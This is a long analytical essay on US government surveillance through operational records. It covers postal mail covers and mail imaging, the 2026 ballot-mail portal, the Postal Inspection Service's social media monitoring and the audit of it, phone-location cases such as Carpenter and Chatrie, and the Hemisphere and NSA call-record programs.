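The current regulation, 39 CFR 233.3, allows a mail cover on five grounds:

- to protect national security
- to locate a fugitive
- to obtain evidence of a crime or attempted crime
- to obtain evidence that someone violated, or tried to violate, a postal statute
- to help identify property or money that the government can seize under forfeiture law

The regulation counts an offense as a crime only if it carries more than a year in prison.

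An investigator requests a mail cover in writing, and one from an outside agency has to give reasonable grounds for needing it. The chief postal inspector decides, or delegates the decision to a few officials. In urgent cases they can act on an oral request that the investigator confirms in writing within days.

Except in fugitive and national security cases, a mail cover lasts up to 30 days, and the investigator can apply to renew it for 30 days at a time. After 120 days, only the chief inspector or a designee at national headquarters can extend it. Postal staff may not record mail between the target and the target's known attorney. Except in fugitive cases, a mail cover must end once the target is indicted for the matter under investigation. The Inspection Service keeps mail cover files for eight years.

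These restrictions should stop an investigator who is merely curious about someone. The main difference from a warrant is that approval comes from the chief postal inspector, whose own inspectors request more mail covers than anyone else, rather than from a judge with no stake in the investigation.

### How many there are, and how many get refused

Some published figures on mail covers include only requests by outside agencies, some also include requests by postal inspectors, and others are counts of pieces of mail. The 2010–2014 totals below come from the senators' account of an audit by the Postal Service's inspector general, and the 2013 figure comes from the same audit. The later figures come from records that the Postal Service gave to Congress and that *The Washington Post* reported in June 2024.

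| Period | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Mail covers requested by postal inspectors | More than 100,000 |
| 2010–2014 | Mail covers requested by outside agencies | More than 35,000 |
| Fiscal year 2013 | Mail covers processed, from both groups | About 49,000 |
| 2015–2023 | Requests by outside agencies | About 6,700 a year |
| 2015–2023 | Letters and packages recorded | More than 312,000 |

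The 2013 figure of 49,000 includes postal inspectors' own requests, while the later figure of 6,700 a year does not, so the difference between them doesn't show that the practice collapsed. If the 35,000 outside requests cover five full years, they average about 7,000 a year, so demand from other agencies has hardly changed.

If the 312,000 recorded pieces came from the roughly 60,000 requests made over nine years, each request yielded about five pieces on average, which is very few for a month of mail at most homes. Many requests may have concerned parcels or particular senders, or the two totals may be for different sets of mail covers.

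Barksdale told the senators that the Inspection Service declines requests that fail to meet the criteria, but he did not say how often. He sent their questions about statistics to the agency's freedom-of-information office. The *Post* reported that officials approved 97% of outside requests. Investigators who know the rules may file only requests that meet them, so that rate alone does not prove that the review is lax.

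In the inspector general's audit of May 2014, auditors examined 196 mail cover requests from outside agencies and found that officials had approved 21% of them without written authority. In 13% of cases, the request lacked an adequate justification or staff had not copied the stated grounds accurately into the system. These failures mattered because a written request stating its grounds is the main protection the regulation offers. A follow-up audit in September 2015 found improvement. According to the U.S. Senate letter, the two audits called for controls to ensure that staff processed mail covers on time and kept accurate data.

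### Photographs of nearly every letter

Postal workers once made mail covers by copying envelopes by hand, and someone had to choose a target first. Sorting machines now photograph nearly all letters to read the address and print a barcode that routes the letter, whether or not anyone is interested in the people named on it.

The Postal Service set up a separate program, Mail Isolation Control and Tracking, after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. It uses images from the sorting machines to trace a dangerous letter back to where it entered the mail. The public learned of it in 2013, when an FBI agent described it in an affidavit about letters containing the poison ricin sent to President Barack Obama and New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg. Investigators had used the images to help work out where the letters were mailed.

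People often confuse these practices with mail covers, but they differ in whose mail they record and why.

| Practice | Whose mail | Purpose | How long records last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail cover | One person or address, after a request | Investigation | Eight years for the files |
| Sorting images | Nearly everyone's | Delivery | A week to 30 days |
| Mail Isolation Control and Tracking | Pieces linked to a dangerous letter, found among the sorting images | Tracing | Depends on the sorting images |

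The retention period for images comes from what Patrick Donahoe, then the postmaster general, told the Associated Press in August 2013. He was describing practice at the time, and the Postal Service could lengthen the period without amending the mail cover regulation.

Mail imaging is the strongest argument against the claim that writing an address down adds nothing. A traditional mail cover records only mail handled after an official approves it. Stored images let an investigator look back at letters that people sent before anyone suspected them. Software that reads addresses for sorting also makes it technically possible to search for every letter sent to a particular organization, a bulk search that no carrier reading envelopes one at a time could carry out.

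There is little public evidence that investigators have used the images this way. In the ricin case, they started from a letter they knew was dangerous, which is close to the program's original purpose. This second use of the images still fits part of Koops's definition of function creep, because most people did not know about it for more than a decade and so could not object.

The rules for using the images were also weak. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Mail Isolation, Control, and Tracking* (December 2013) recommended that the Postal Service put someone in overall charge of the program and adopt formal procedures, including "specific procedures and controls for using mail image information". Managers agreed to both recommendations, twelve years into the program and only after a criminal case had made it public.

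### Postal inspectors and immigration enforcement

In June 2025, House Oversight Democrats (2025) wrote to the Postal Service about immigration officials' possible use of postal records to find people to deport, citing a *Washington Post* report. Immigration officials had reportedly asked the Postal Inspection Service for mail covers, package tracking data, credit card data and IP addresses, which identify internet connections. Postal inspectors had also joined an April raid on a Colorado nightclub in which officers detained more than 100 immigrants.

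The letter records what officials reportedly asked for, and the Democrats were writing partly to find out what they had received.

For mail covers, the five permitted grounds should rule out many such requests. Being in the country without permission is generally a civil matter, and a first unlawful entry carries at most six months in prison, too little to count as a crime under the regulation. The regulation defines a fugitive as someone fleeing prosecution or punishment for a crime, so ignoring a deportation order does not make a person a fugitive. Reentering the country after deportation is a felony, so an investigator could seek a mail cover for that. These limits work only if the reviewing officials read each request closely, and the 2014 audit found that they often had not.

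Package tracking and payment data fall outside the mail cover regulation. The House Democrats say that the Privacy Act, which governs federal agencies' records about individuals, largely protects this data and allows sharing only in limited situations.

They also worried that immigration work would take inspectors away from mail theft and fraud. In August 2026, the inspector general found that this had not happened (Newhouse, 2026, *Postal inspectors aren’t being pulled away from mail crime investigations*). The finding is reassuring about staffing, but inspectors could hand over a great deal of data without spending much time on it.

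### The ballot-mail database

In 2026 the Postal Service used the legal precedent for mail covers to defend collecting much more data. On March 31, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the postmaster general to propose new conditions for mailing ballots in federal elections. The Postal Service received more than 200,000 comments on its proposal and issued the final rule, *Ballot Mail For Federal Elections* (USPS, 2026), in August.

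The rule requires states that mail ballots to put a unique barcode on each outgoing and return envelope. They must also upload each recipient's name, address and barcode numbers to a Postal Service website, the Federal Ballot Mail Portal. Postal staff check a sample of barcodes against the uploaded data before accepting a mailing, and send back mailings that fail. The Postal Service planned to keep the records for five years.

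The government's own documents show that police could have used this data. *Emergency Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (Shumate, McArthur and colleagues, 2026), which Justice Department lawyers filed in a federal appeals court, describes the required upload of names, addresses and barcodes. It also quotes the rule's aim of helping law enforcement "better detect potential issues meriting further investigation".

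The Postal Service says in its mail voting rule that federal law enforcement will get a list of the people each state intended to send a ballot, along with the barcode data (quoted in Mock, 2026, *USPS pushes final mail voting rule forward, despite court injunctions blocking it*).

It is less clear whether the Postal Service would have sent the whole list automatically or answered requests. USPS's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2026) denies any plan to share the data with the Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement, but says the department could obtain the data if it had a law enforcement need.

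Some commenters objected that this would let the government search voters' information without suspecting anyone. USPS answered, citing *Choate*, that courts see no reasonable expectation of privacy in the outside of an envelope, so using the information there is not a search. It described mail covers as images of mail in its custody that it makes "for general law enforcement purposes". Three years earlier, Barksdale had assured the senators that mail covers were "not a large-scale surveillance apparatus" and that officials reviewed each request. The Postal Service was now using a practice it had defended as narrow to justify listing everyone to whom a state mailed a ballot.

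The argument for mail covers begins with the carrier's need to read the address. That need does not extend to a national database of who is getting a ballot. The names in it would come from lists that election officials upload, rather than from anyone reading the mail. They would not be operational data in the ordinary sense, because the Postal Service already delivers ballots without such a database.

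The Postal Service's best reply is that the portal would hold nothing beyond what is printed on the envelopes, and that states already have the information. That is true of each entry, but the portal would give investigators a ready-made list of a state's mail voters that they would otherwise have to compile from envelopes collected across the postal network. Combined with barcode scans, the list might also show when a particular voter's ballot came back through the mail.

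USPS drew a similar line between address and contents for voting. The Privacy Act restricts federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. USPS argues that "how" refers to the content of a ballot, so the restriction does not cover a record that a state planned to mail someone a ballot. It also argues that the Act exempts authorized law enforcement activity. On this reading, the restriction would do little to stop the government from recording who votes by mail, as long as it did not record whom they voted for.

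Shumate and colleagues also make practical arguments for the government, saying that states would still decide who gets a ballot and that postal staff would not check anyone's eligibility. The barcodes and envelope designs had been recommended practice for years, and some states already used them. A standard barcode can help postal workers find a delayed ballot, which is a sound reason to put one on the envelope but a much weaker reason to give police a list of names.

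Courts stopped the plan for the 2026 midterms. *Memorandum and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motions for a Preliminary Injunction* (Talwani, 2026) recounts the dispute. Judge Indira Talwani of the federal trial court in Massachusetts had blocked the relevant part of the executive order for 23 states and the District of Columbia, and on August 11 she blocked it nationwide. The Postal Service still issued its rule on August 21, but said it would not apply the rule to the midterms unless it got relief from the injunctions. Three days later the Supreme Court lifted the first injunction, ruling that the states should not have sued before there was a final rule, and Talwani dissolved the second. The states and several voting groups then challenged the rule itself, and on September 4 she blocked its mandatory parts for elections through November 3.

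An appeals court refused to lift that order on September 10, according to Michigan Public's *USPS plan to restrict mail-in voting remains blocked after appeals panel ruling* (2026). American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group that is suing the Postal Service for records about the portal, reports that the Supreme Court also left it in place on September 14. The group cites a whistleblower's allegation that postal staff resumed building the portal in late July while an injunction still forbade it. USPS says its work always complied with court orders.

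The distinction between address and contents played no visible part in stopping the plan. According to Shumate and colleagues, who were appealing the ruling, Talwani found that postal law did not authorize the agency to issue the rule and that the rule was unconstitutional. The Constitution leaves states to run federal elections unless Congress steps in, so a similar database about other mail would not face that obstacle. Her order still let states use the portal voluntarily. It covered only elections through November 3, 2026, so it does not stop the Postal Service from demanding the same data for later ones.

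## The agency's mission as a limit: postal monitoring of social media

The main limit on what postal inspectors may investigate is their agency's mission. Federal law gives them power over postal offenses, postal property and the use of the mail, and lets the attorney general and the Postal Service agree to extend that power to other laws. According to the USPS Office of Inspector General's audit *U.S. Postal Inspection Service's Online Analytical Support Activities* (2022), the work of the Inspection Service's analysts must have an identified connection to the mail, postal crime, or the safety of postal staff and buildings before it begins. The Service's managers agree that this connection, called the postal nexus, is required.

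In 2020 and 2021 the Service's analysts searched social media for planned protests and sometimes reported on them without identifying a postal nexus. A threat to burn down a post office clearly has such a nexus, but an invitation to a march has one only if something ties the march to the mail.

This is mainly a case of mission creep, because the agency's activities changed and the posts came from public sites. However, the unit's written procedures listed "Postal Service backend and network data exploitation" among its tasks. That presumably means searching the Postal Service's own computer systems, which hold operational data.

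### From drug markets to protests

Barksdale, the chief postal inspector, testified that the Service developed the program around 2017 to combat opioids and other illegal drugs in the mail, according to Reason's *Documents reveal the Postal Service's broad surveillance of political activists* (2026). The Service first called the unit the Dark Web Program, after the part of the internet that people can reach only with software that hides their location. In October 2018 the Service renamed it the Internet Covert Operations Program (iCOP) and expanded it to support all online covert operations. The unit also began to offer facial recognition and social media monitoring.

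The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that later sued over the program, says the analysts use three software products. Clearview AI compares a photograph with more than 3 billion images taken from social media and other sites. A platform from Zignal Labs can trace a "narrative" back to the person who started it. A third product creates anonymous email and social media accounts for the analysts to use.

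Each addition is easy to justify for drug cases. An inspector who knows a dealer only by an alias and a photograph has good reason to want facial recognition. But the software works just as well on a photograph taken at a demonstration, and no one has to buy anything new to do that. This is the kind of gradual change Koops describes.

The public learned about the monitoring on April 21, 2021, when Yahoo News published a bulletin from the previous month. In it, analysts described online activity about protests planned for March 20, including posts on Parler and Telegram, two platforms popular with the right. In *Postal Inspection Service acknowledges role in covert monitoring*, McAllister reports that the Service said it "occasionally reviews" public information to assess threats to postal staff and facilities. The Service would not discuss its methods (Common Dreams, 2021). A week after the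 disclosure, managers told staff that the analysts would be called the Analytics Team.

In a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2021), its Democratic chair and senior Republican objected to the monitoring and asked the Postal Service's inspector general to investigate. According to the letter, the Service had confirmed in briefings that analysts looked for "inflammatory" posts and shared details with other federal agencies. The two members also asked who had approved the expansion beyond drug interdiction, and why.

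### What the auditors found

The inspector general's auditors examined the unit's work from October 2018 to June 2021. They checked automated searches, requests from inspectors, and analysts' reports on threats unrelated to a specific investigation.

| Work examined | Number examined | No postal nexus shown |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search profiles in one monitoring tool | 10 | 1 |
| Requests from inspectors | 434 | 122 (28%) |
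| Threat reports | 70 | 18 (26%) |

A search profile is a list of keywords that the tool constantly searches for on public websites. From February 19 to April 21, 2021, one profile used words such as "protest," "attack" and "destroy" without any term related to the mail, postal crime or postal safety. The auditors concluded that these searches exceeded the Service's legal authority. The profile ended the day Yahoo News published its story. Nine days later, one of the Service's lawyers recommended removing "protest" from a second profile to protect people's constitutional rights.

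The finding on requests is weaker. The auditors drew a statistical sample of 160 of the 692 cases that had used the unit and read their 434 requests. In 122 requests, the inspector had not documented a connection to the agency's mission. In 14 requests for facial recognition, inspectors left blank both the description of the investigation and the help they wanted.

Of the 122 requests, 120 belonged to area cases, which inspectors use for preliminary work in a broad field such as mail theft. Managers later gave reasonable explanations for 113 of those 120, but no documents to support them. They could not explain the other seven, in some cases because the inspector had left the Service. The remaining two requests came from a full investigation that, according to its file, had no known connection to the mail when it opened. Managers could not show that anyone had found one before it closed.

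The 28% figure therefore measures missing documentation, not the share of illegal work. If the managers' explanations are accurate, only nine requests, about 2%, had no plausible connection to the mail. More than half of the 1,745 assignments the unit completed by March 2021 were ordinary policing of drugs in the mail or mail theft.

But the explanations came only after auditors asked for them. The rule requires a nexus before work begins, and a reason given two years later cannot show that the inspector had it in mind at the time.

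The threat reports are more troubling because all 18 that showed no nexus were about political activity. Seventeen covered protests and one covered the 2020 election. Managers said all 18 concerned the safety of officers, employees or buildings, but the auditors could not check this because analysts had written the reports on their own initiative or on unrecorded instructions. Other protest reports listed the number of postal buildings near a planned demonstration and their distance from it, so analysts knew how to show a connection when there was one.

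The Service rejects the conclusion that it broke the law. It told The Washington Times (2022) that its activities were "within its legal authority as set forth by federal statutes and case law."

### Searching first and finding a nexus later

The program manager told the auditors that the unit left postal terms out of the profile so that it could identify threats broadly and then assess whether any had a postal nexus.

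This makes some sense, because a person who plans to set fire to a row of buildings may never mention that one of them is a post office. A search limited to postal words would miss the threat.

A postal nexus is supposed to be the reason for a search, but here analysts could read any post about a protest to find out whether it concerned the mail. The nexus rule would then restrict only what they did with the results, and the 17 protest reports suggest that it did not reliably restrict even that. The same reasoning would justify searching everything, since any post might turn out to have a postal connection. Sacramento's bulk searches of electricity records also came before any suspicion.

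Such a search is also likely to be inefficient, because few people who write about protests are threatening a post office.

In their response to the audit, the Service's managers argued more persuasively that only the purpose of a search, not each keyword, needs a postal nexus. On this view, an analyst looking for dangers to letter carriers may search for "attack." The auditors replied that the automated searches consisted only of keywords, and that nobody had recorded why the unit set up the profile. The managers' principle is reasonable, but it limits analysts only if someone records the purpose before the search starts.

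The managers also argued that inspectors did not need to state a nexus in each request, because every request includes a case number and opening a case requires a nexus. That argument has the same flaw as the broad search. According to the auditors, inspectors use information from area cases to develop a nexus, so an area case number does not prove that a nexus already exists.

### What the released bulletins contain

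EFF requested records about the program's purpose, legal basis and safeguards eight days after the Yahoo News story, according to the complaint it filed that July (EFF, 2021). More complete information took more than five years to obtain. During that time, the agency lost access to a large collection of emails about the program because of technical failures.

Mackey (2026) writes in *Postal Service Surveilled Protest Activities Online With Little Rules, Oversight* that the records cover protests "across the political spectrum." Reason lists bulletins on the Million MAGA March in support of Donald Trump, a gun-rights event and counter-protest in Virginia, a nationwide "Save the Post Office Saturday," and protests outside the Washington home of Louis DeJoy, then the postmaster general.

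An earlier, heavily redacted release shows some of what analysts wrote. The Washington Times reported in September 2022 that one bulletin predicted traffic delays from the Million MAGA March and noted that someone had posted the event on a "conservative forum." Another described the state of emergency in Louisville before the announcement about the investigation into Breonna Taylor's death. In January 2021, analysts judged that Parler's removal from the internet had probably disrupted plans for Inauguration Day protests.

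The range of targets is evidence that the unit was not watching only one political side, but it does not show that the monitoring was connected to the mail. The strength of that connection varies widely among the bulletins. A protest at the postmaster general's home plainly concerns the safety of a postal official. Traffic delays can hold up mail trucks, but by that standard almost any large public event would qualify. Parler's troubles have the least apparent connection to the mail.

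Another weakness of the rule is that it gives postal analysts the most freedom to watch critics of their own agency. A postal nexus is easier to show for a protest about the Postal Service, such as "Save the Post Office Saturday," than for a march about gun laws. A mission limit restricts the subjects an agency may look into, so people who protest about a permitted subject need some other protection for their speech. The lawyer who wanted "protest" removed from a search profile was applying that kind of protection.

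Mackey says that the unit "routinely" went through posts about protests and that there are few records of oversight or legal justification. This is hard to reconcile with the Service's 2021 claim that it did so "occasionally." The shortage of records does not prove that there was little oversight, especially since the agency has lost emails. But the auditors, who could interview the staff, found much the same thing. Managers had not involved the Service's lawyers in developing the program, and its procedures did not require anyone to approve keywords or document the work analysts did without a request.

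Analysts also did not keep their search terms or working material, except what went into reports and drafts. The managers cited the Privacy Act's restriction on keeping records of First Amendment activity. The auditors replied that if the searches were authorized, as the managers insisted, the Act's law enforcement exemption applied and the Service should have kept the records.

### Six recommendations, all closed

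The auditors made six recommendations. They asked the Service to:

- review the whole unit and set up a process to ensure that its work is authorized
- have lawyers approve search keywords in writing, including any changes
- require inspectors to state the postal nexus in each request
- have lawyers approve work that analysts start without a request
- identify the nexus in every report
- set rules for keeping records and storing sensitive information

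The second item covers changes because deleting a word can widen a search. If an analyst removes "post office" from a profile that pairs it with "attack," the tool will return threats against anything. At first the Service's lawyers reviewed only additions; they began checking deletions in January 2022.

Managers agreed to the full review but rejected the third, fourth and fifth recommendations, saying they would adjust the procedures if the review showed they needed to. The USPS Office of Inspector General now lists all six recommendations as closed. The auditors had said they would close a recommendation only after confirming it in writing, so they were presumably satisfied with the Service's response.

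Closure is good evidence that the Service took some corrective action, but weak evidence that analysts follow the new procedures. Auditors would have to draw a new sample of requests and reports to find out, much as they returned to mail covers in 2015. The bulletins released to EFF can't show whether analysts comply, because they date from 2020 and 2021. Even if everyone complies, the agency's own lawyers approve the searches, so the nexus rule still has no outside check.

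### A lawsuit dismissed without a ruling on the program

EPIC sued in August 2021, arguing that the Postal Service had to complete a privacy impact assessment before using facial recognition and social media monitoring. In such an assessment, an agency states what information it will collect, why, how it will use it and with whom it will share it. This would have supplied the written statement of purpose that the auditors found missing. When EPIC requested the assessment, the Postal Service searched and found none.

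Judge Trevor McFadden dismissed the case on March 25, 2022, the day the auditors issued their findings. He ruled that EPIC lacked standing because it had not shown the kind of injury needed to sue (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2022). EPIC could not rely on being denied information, because Congress wrote the requirement to protect individual privacy. Its members were individuals, but they alleged only that the Service had skipped a required step, not that it had disclosed, or was likely to disclose, their personal information to anyone outside the agency.

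McFadden did not decide whether the monitoring was lawful, and he did not have to rule on the Service's claim, described by EPIC, that it was exempt from the laws EPIC relied on. The docket reproduced in *EPIC v. United States Postal Service* (Hudson-Erdman and Sheppard, 2021), last updated in March 2026, lists no appeal.

The ruling makes it hard for people to use the assessment requirement to challenge surveillance that stays inside an agency. A protester who can show that monitoring harmed their freedom of association may have a better chance. EPIC had not claimed such an injury, which is why McFadden set aside Supreme Court cases on that right.

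### Adding customers' shipping records

In December 2021, while the audit was under way, the Postal Service proposed giving its inspectors easier access to operational data. Its notice described new software for link analysis, which finds connections between records in separate systems. The software would combine eight items, including names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, tracking numbers and IP addresses. These would come from inspectors' own files and from three customer systems: online registration, Click-N-Ship (a service for printing postage at home) and postage meter accounts. The Postal Service would keep the records for up to 15 years.

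One of the other two items was "Moniker," probably an online alias. An inspector with a username from a social media post might use the software to find a home address and a parcel. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a protester, but doing so would link the monitoring of public posts to data that people supplied to send mail.

EPIC (2022) urged the Postal Service to drop the plan, citing the conflict of interest in housing a police force inside an organization that provides a basic public service. The Postal Service published the change and invited comments, which it had not done for the protest monitoring. It said it expected no adverse effect on privacy rights.

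The notice gives the new purpose as supporting "criminal investigations," without limiting these to postal crime. The nexus rule is therefore the main safeguard against an inspector using customers' records in an unrelated case, and that rule depends on the agency's mission, which can expand. Postal inspectors have since joined a Homeland Security task force for finding and deporting immigrants, according to a *Washington Post* report republished by Reader Supported News as *USPS Law Enforcement Assists Trump 'Mass Deportation' Effort, Sources and Records Show*.

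## Records held by a company: phone calls and phone location

Postal inspectors work for the organization that handles the mail, but police who want phone records have to get them from a private company. Under the third-party doctrine, customers have weaker constitutional protection for records that a company holds. The doctrine still covers lists of calls, but in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to records of where a phone has been.

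### The argument for the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant for anything that counts as a search. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the government obtained a man's canceled checks and deposit slips from his bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police had a phone company record the numbers a robbery suspect dialed at home. The Supreme Court ruled that neither was a search.

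The Court reasoned that customers knowingly give this information to the company, as callers do when they dial a number. The company's staff can see it, and the company uses it in its own business. Customers therefore take the risk that the company will pass it on to the government, so they cannot reasonably expect privacy and the government needs no warrant to get it.

This argument is convincing when someone tells a secret to an acquaintance who then goes to the police, but less so for a phone call, because nobody can make one without telling the phone company which number to connect. The argument also depends on treating the company and the police as the same audience, as the argument for mail covers does. In a separate opinion in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch doubts that most Americans expect no privacy in records held by their banks, pharmacists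 or doctors.

### Carpenter's reply

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) arose from a police investigation of a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores. Without a warrant, police obtained records of the cell sites that suspect Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. Carriers collect these records for their own purposes, such as finding weak spots in their networks. The records showed Carpenter's location an average of 101 times a day, each time to within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles.

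One of the Court's two reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine was how much the records reveal. A phone goes with its owner to homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, and the carrier's records let police reconstruct those movements long afterward. Police don't have to decide in advance whom to follow, because the carrier has already logged every customer's location.

The other reason was that customers do not really share their location. The phone creates the log automatically, and people can hardly take part in modern life without a phone. This undercuts the claim that customers knowingly take a risk.

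The second reason would also seem to protect dialed numbers, since people can hardly avoid making calls either. The Court left *Smith* and *Miller* in place, so the distinction depends mainly on how revealing the records are. But researchers have predicted wealth and loan repayment from long call logs, which can reveal much more than the few numbers police wanted in *Smith*. Just Security's legal analysis *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that the Court has never fully explained why it treats these records differently.

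*Carpenter* held that obtaining seven days of location records was a search, but did not decide whether police could obtain records covering a shorter period without a warrant.

### Geofence warrants and the current rule

The Court answered that question on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie*. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019. He appeared to be talking on a cell phone beforehand, according to witnesses and camera footage. Police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a certain area at a certain time.

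The warrant covered Google's Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 meters. Over 500 million people had turned it on. Google first gave police location data, without names, for 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during a one-hour period. Police then picked nine of them and received two hours of location data for each, including places outside the 150-meter radius. Finally, police obtained the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

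Such warrants had spread quickly. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The government argued that obtaining two hours of location data is not a search because the data reveals too little. The Court answered that even one trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer can be private, and that police could use data from a short period to see who attended a political rally. It also saw no workable way to set a time limit. It asked whether police could obtain six hours of data without conducting a search, then obtain six more after a half-hour break.

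The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. The Court replied that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not explain how often or how precisely Google would track them. In any case, almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to turn something on.

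Six of the nine justices agreed that the police had carried out a search. Under the current rule, police conduct a search when they obtain a person's past phone-location records from a company, however short a period the records cover. They generally need a warrant, except in an emergency. *Smith* and *Miller* still apply to dialed numbers and bank records.

Gorsuch reached the same result by treating Location History as Chatrie's property, partly because Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. That approach might protect operational data less well, since customers usually have no such control over a phone company's call records.

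The Court sent back to the appeals court the question of whether the warrant was valid, which is the harder question for bulk searches. Chatrie argued that Google had to search all of its Location History users to find the few inside the circle, and that no warrant can authorize such a search. Just Security points out that if he is right, police would also no longer be able to use "tower dumps," the records of every phone that connected to a particular tower. Otherwise, police will still need a warrant, but a judge could approve a search that starts with every user's data.

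Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled against the later stages of the search. Police had first asked for more data on all 19 users. The warrant didn't require them to shorten the list, and they did so only because Google insisted. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. This protects its users however the courts rule, but another company that keeps similar records may still have to produce them.

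### How Hemisphere searches call records

Because *Smith* still governs call records, a subpoena is often enough to get them. Under the Hemisphere program, the government paid AT&T to search its records for police. Wyden (2023), citing slides from the White House drug-policy office, told the attorney general in a letter that AT&T's records went back to 1987 and grew by four billion a day.

The program began in 2007. An investigator sends a subpoena with a target phone number, and an AT&T analyst searches the records. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019), reissued in March 2025 with fewer redactions, describes the basic result as a list of every number in contact with the target, typically over the past 90 days, with the date, time and length of each call. Some results also show which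 city, state or country a cell phone was in when it was away from its home area.

AT&T could also supply a second level of records, covering the calls of everyone who had been in touch with the target. If a target has 50 contacts, and each of them has 50 others, a search that begins with one suspect could reach 2,550 people. If the suspect had called a dentist, for example, those people could include the dentist's other patients.

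Another service identified a suspect's replacement phone. A senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in The Intercept's *DEA Insiders Warned About Legality of Phone Tracking Program*, thinks this probably required AT&T to do its own analysis. One natural method would be to look for a new number with the old phone's calling habits. Even though the subpoena names one target, this would be a bulk search, because the company would have to compare many people's habits to find a match. An analyst at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), Hemisphere's largest federal user, told the inspector general that Hemisphere correctly picked out relevant numbers about 80% of the time, but the inspector general could not confirm this.

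The third-party doctrine fits Hemisphere poorly. AT&T's wholesale division carries calls for other phone companies, so the records include people who were never its customers. Someone who chose a rival carrier did not knowingly give AT&T anything. A phone company needs call records for billing, but it doesn't need records from 1987 for current bills. When AT&T's analysts look for a suspect's new phone, they produce something for the police rather than hand over a record the company made for itself.

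The DEA argued that Hemisphere did not belong in a review of bulk data, because it was not a DEA program and each request named a target. The inspector general disagreed, saying that the legal and privacy problems "may change but do not disappear" when a private company does the searching.

### Drug cases, funding and legal doubts

Hemisphere got its money through an anti-drug grant program, but officials disagree about whether police could use it only for drug cases. The White House drug office told Wyden that use was "strictly limited to counternarcotics investigations" and that audits enforced this. Officials at the Houston anti-drug office, which managed the contract, told his staff that searches did not have to support a drug case. They also said any police agency in the country could contact AT&T's analyst. They said a subpoena was enough except in California and Texas, where state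 law requires a court order.

The Houston officials were closer to the daily use of the service, so their account is hard to dismiss. The White House office had no access to the service and relied on audits by AT&T and the Houston office itself.

The grant arrangement also let Hemisphere avoid a privacy review. According to Wyden, the Justice Department would have had to publish a privacy impact assessment if an agency such as the DEA had paid AT&T directly.

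White House funding stopped in 2013, after *The New York Times* revealed the program, but the searches continued. Regional anti-drug offices bought the service directly, and it became known as Data Analytical Services. White House funding resumed in 2017 with $300,000. The White House awarded no new money in 2021, when funds left over from 2020 covered the cost, and it awarded $270,000 in 2022. Its awards from 2009 to 2022 totaled about $6.2 million and paid for access to decades of records that AT&T had already collected.

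The inspector general found that officials had questioned the program's legality on four occasions:

- In 2007 a DEA supervisor asked the agency's lawyers to confirm that they had approved the program. They asked for more details about the location data, and the inspector general found no sign that they ever resolved the issue.
- In 2008 a senior DEA agent warned that one use of the program could cause "major problems" for the agency's subpoena power. Headquarters issued guidelines, but a supervisor who ran one of the Hemisphere centers for five years said she had never seen them.
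- In August 2010 the FBI suspended its own use. It resumed in March 2011 but refused some kinds of data that the DEA still accepted.
- In January 2013 a DEA lawyer concluded in a draft memo that the subpoenas were legal, but that it might be wiser not to use them for location data. The agency never finalized the memo and went on collecting the data when it was available.

These doubts don't prove that Hemisphere was illegal, and the only detailed analysis was largely favorable. But the DEA used the program for years without a completed legal opinion, while the FBI, working under the same statutes, decided that some of the results were off-limits.

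Courts had little chance to settle the matter because investigators had instructions to keep Hemisphere results out of court papers and obtain the same evidence again with an ordinary subpoena, a practice called parallel construction. A defendant who saw only that subpoena would not know about the Hemisphere search, and so could not challenge it. The inspector general found nothing inherently wrong with the practice, comparing it to confirming a confidential tip, but warned against using it to keep prosecutors from working out what they must disclose.

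In September 2024 the Biden administration told Wyden's office that it had stopped funding Hemisphere, according to The Intercept. This is the latest public information on the program's status, but it may not mean the program has ended. Police kept using Hemisphere the last time White House funding stopped, and ending a grant does not delete AT&T's records.

### When the government kept the records itself

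From the 1990s until 2013, the DEA ran a separate program that collected call records in bulk. It subpoenaed phone companies for records of every call from the United States to countries it linked to drugs. The law allowed it to demand records "relevant or material" to a drug investigation, but it collected these before anyone had tied them to a case. It then let other agencies use them in investigations with no apparent connection to drugs. The records' purpose had already changed when they left the phone companies, and this second change was function creep within the DEA's own database.

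The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence, had a larger program for counterterrorism. An order that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 required Verizon to hand over all its customers' call records every day. The NSA kept such records for five years. Analysts started each search from a phone number they reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism. They could look at that number's contacts, those people's contacts and, until 2014, the contacts of that second group.

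The NSA did not reliably follow the rule about starting numbers. In 2009 the government admitted to the court overseeing the program that the agency had been checking new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the required standard.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in January 2014 that it knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the NSA relied on did not authorize the program. The following month Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to get a court order based on a specific number or other identifier to obtain them. The DEA had made a similar change in 2014, leaving the bulk records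 with the phone company and sending the company the numbers to search.

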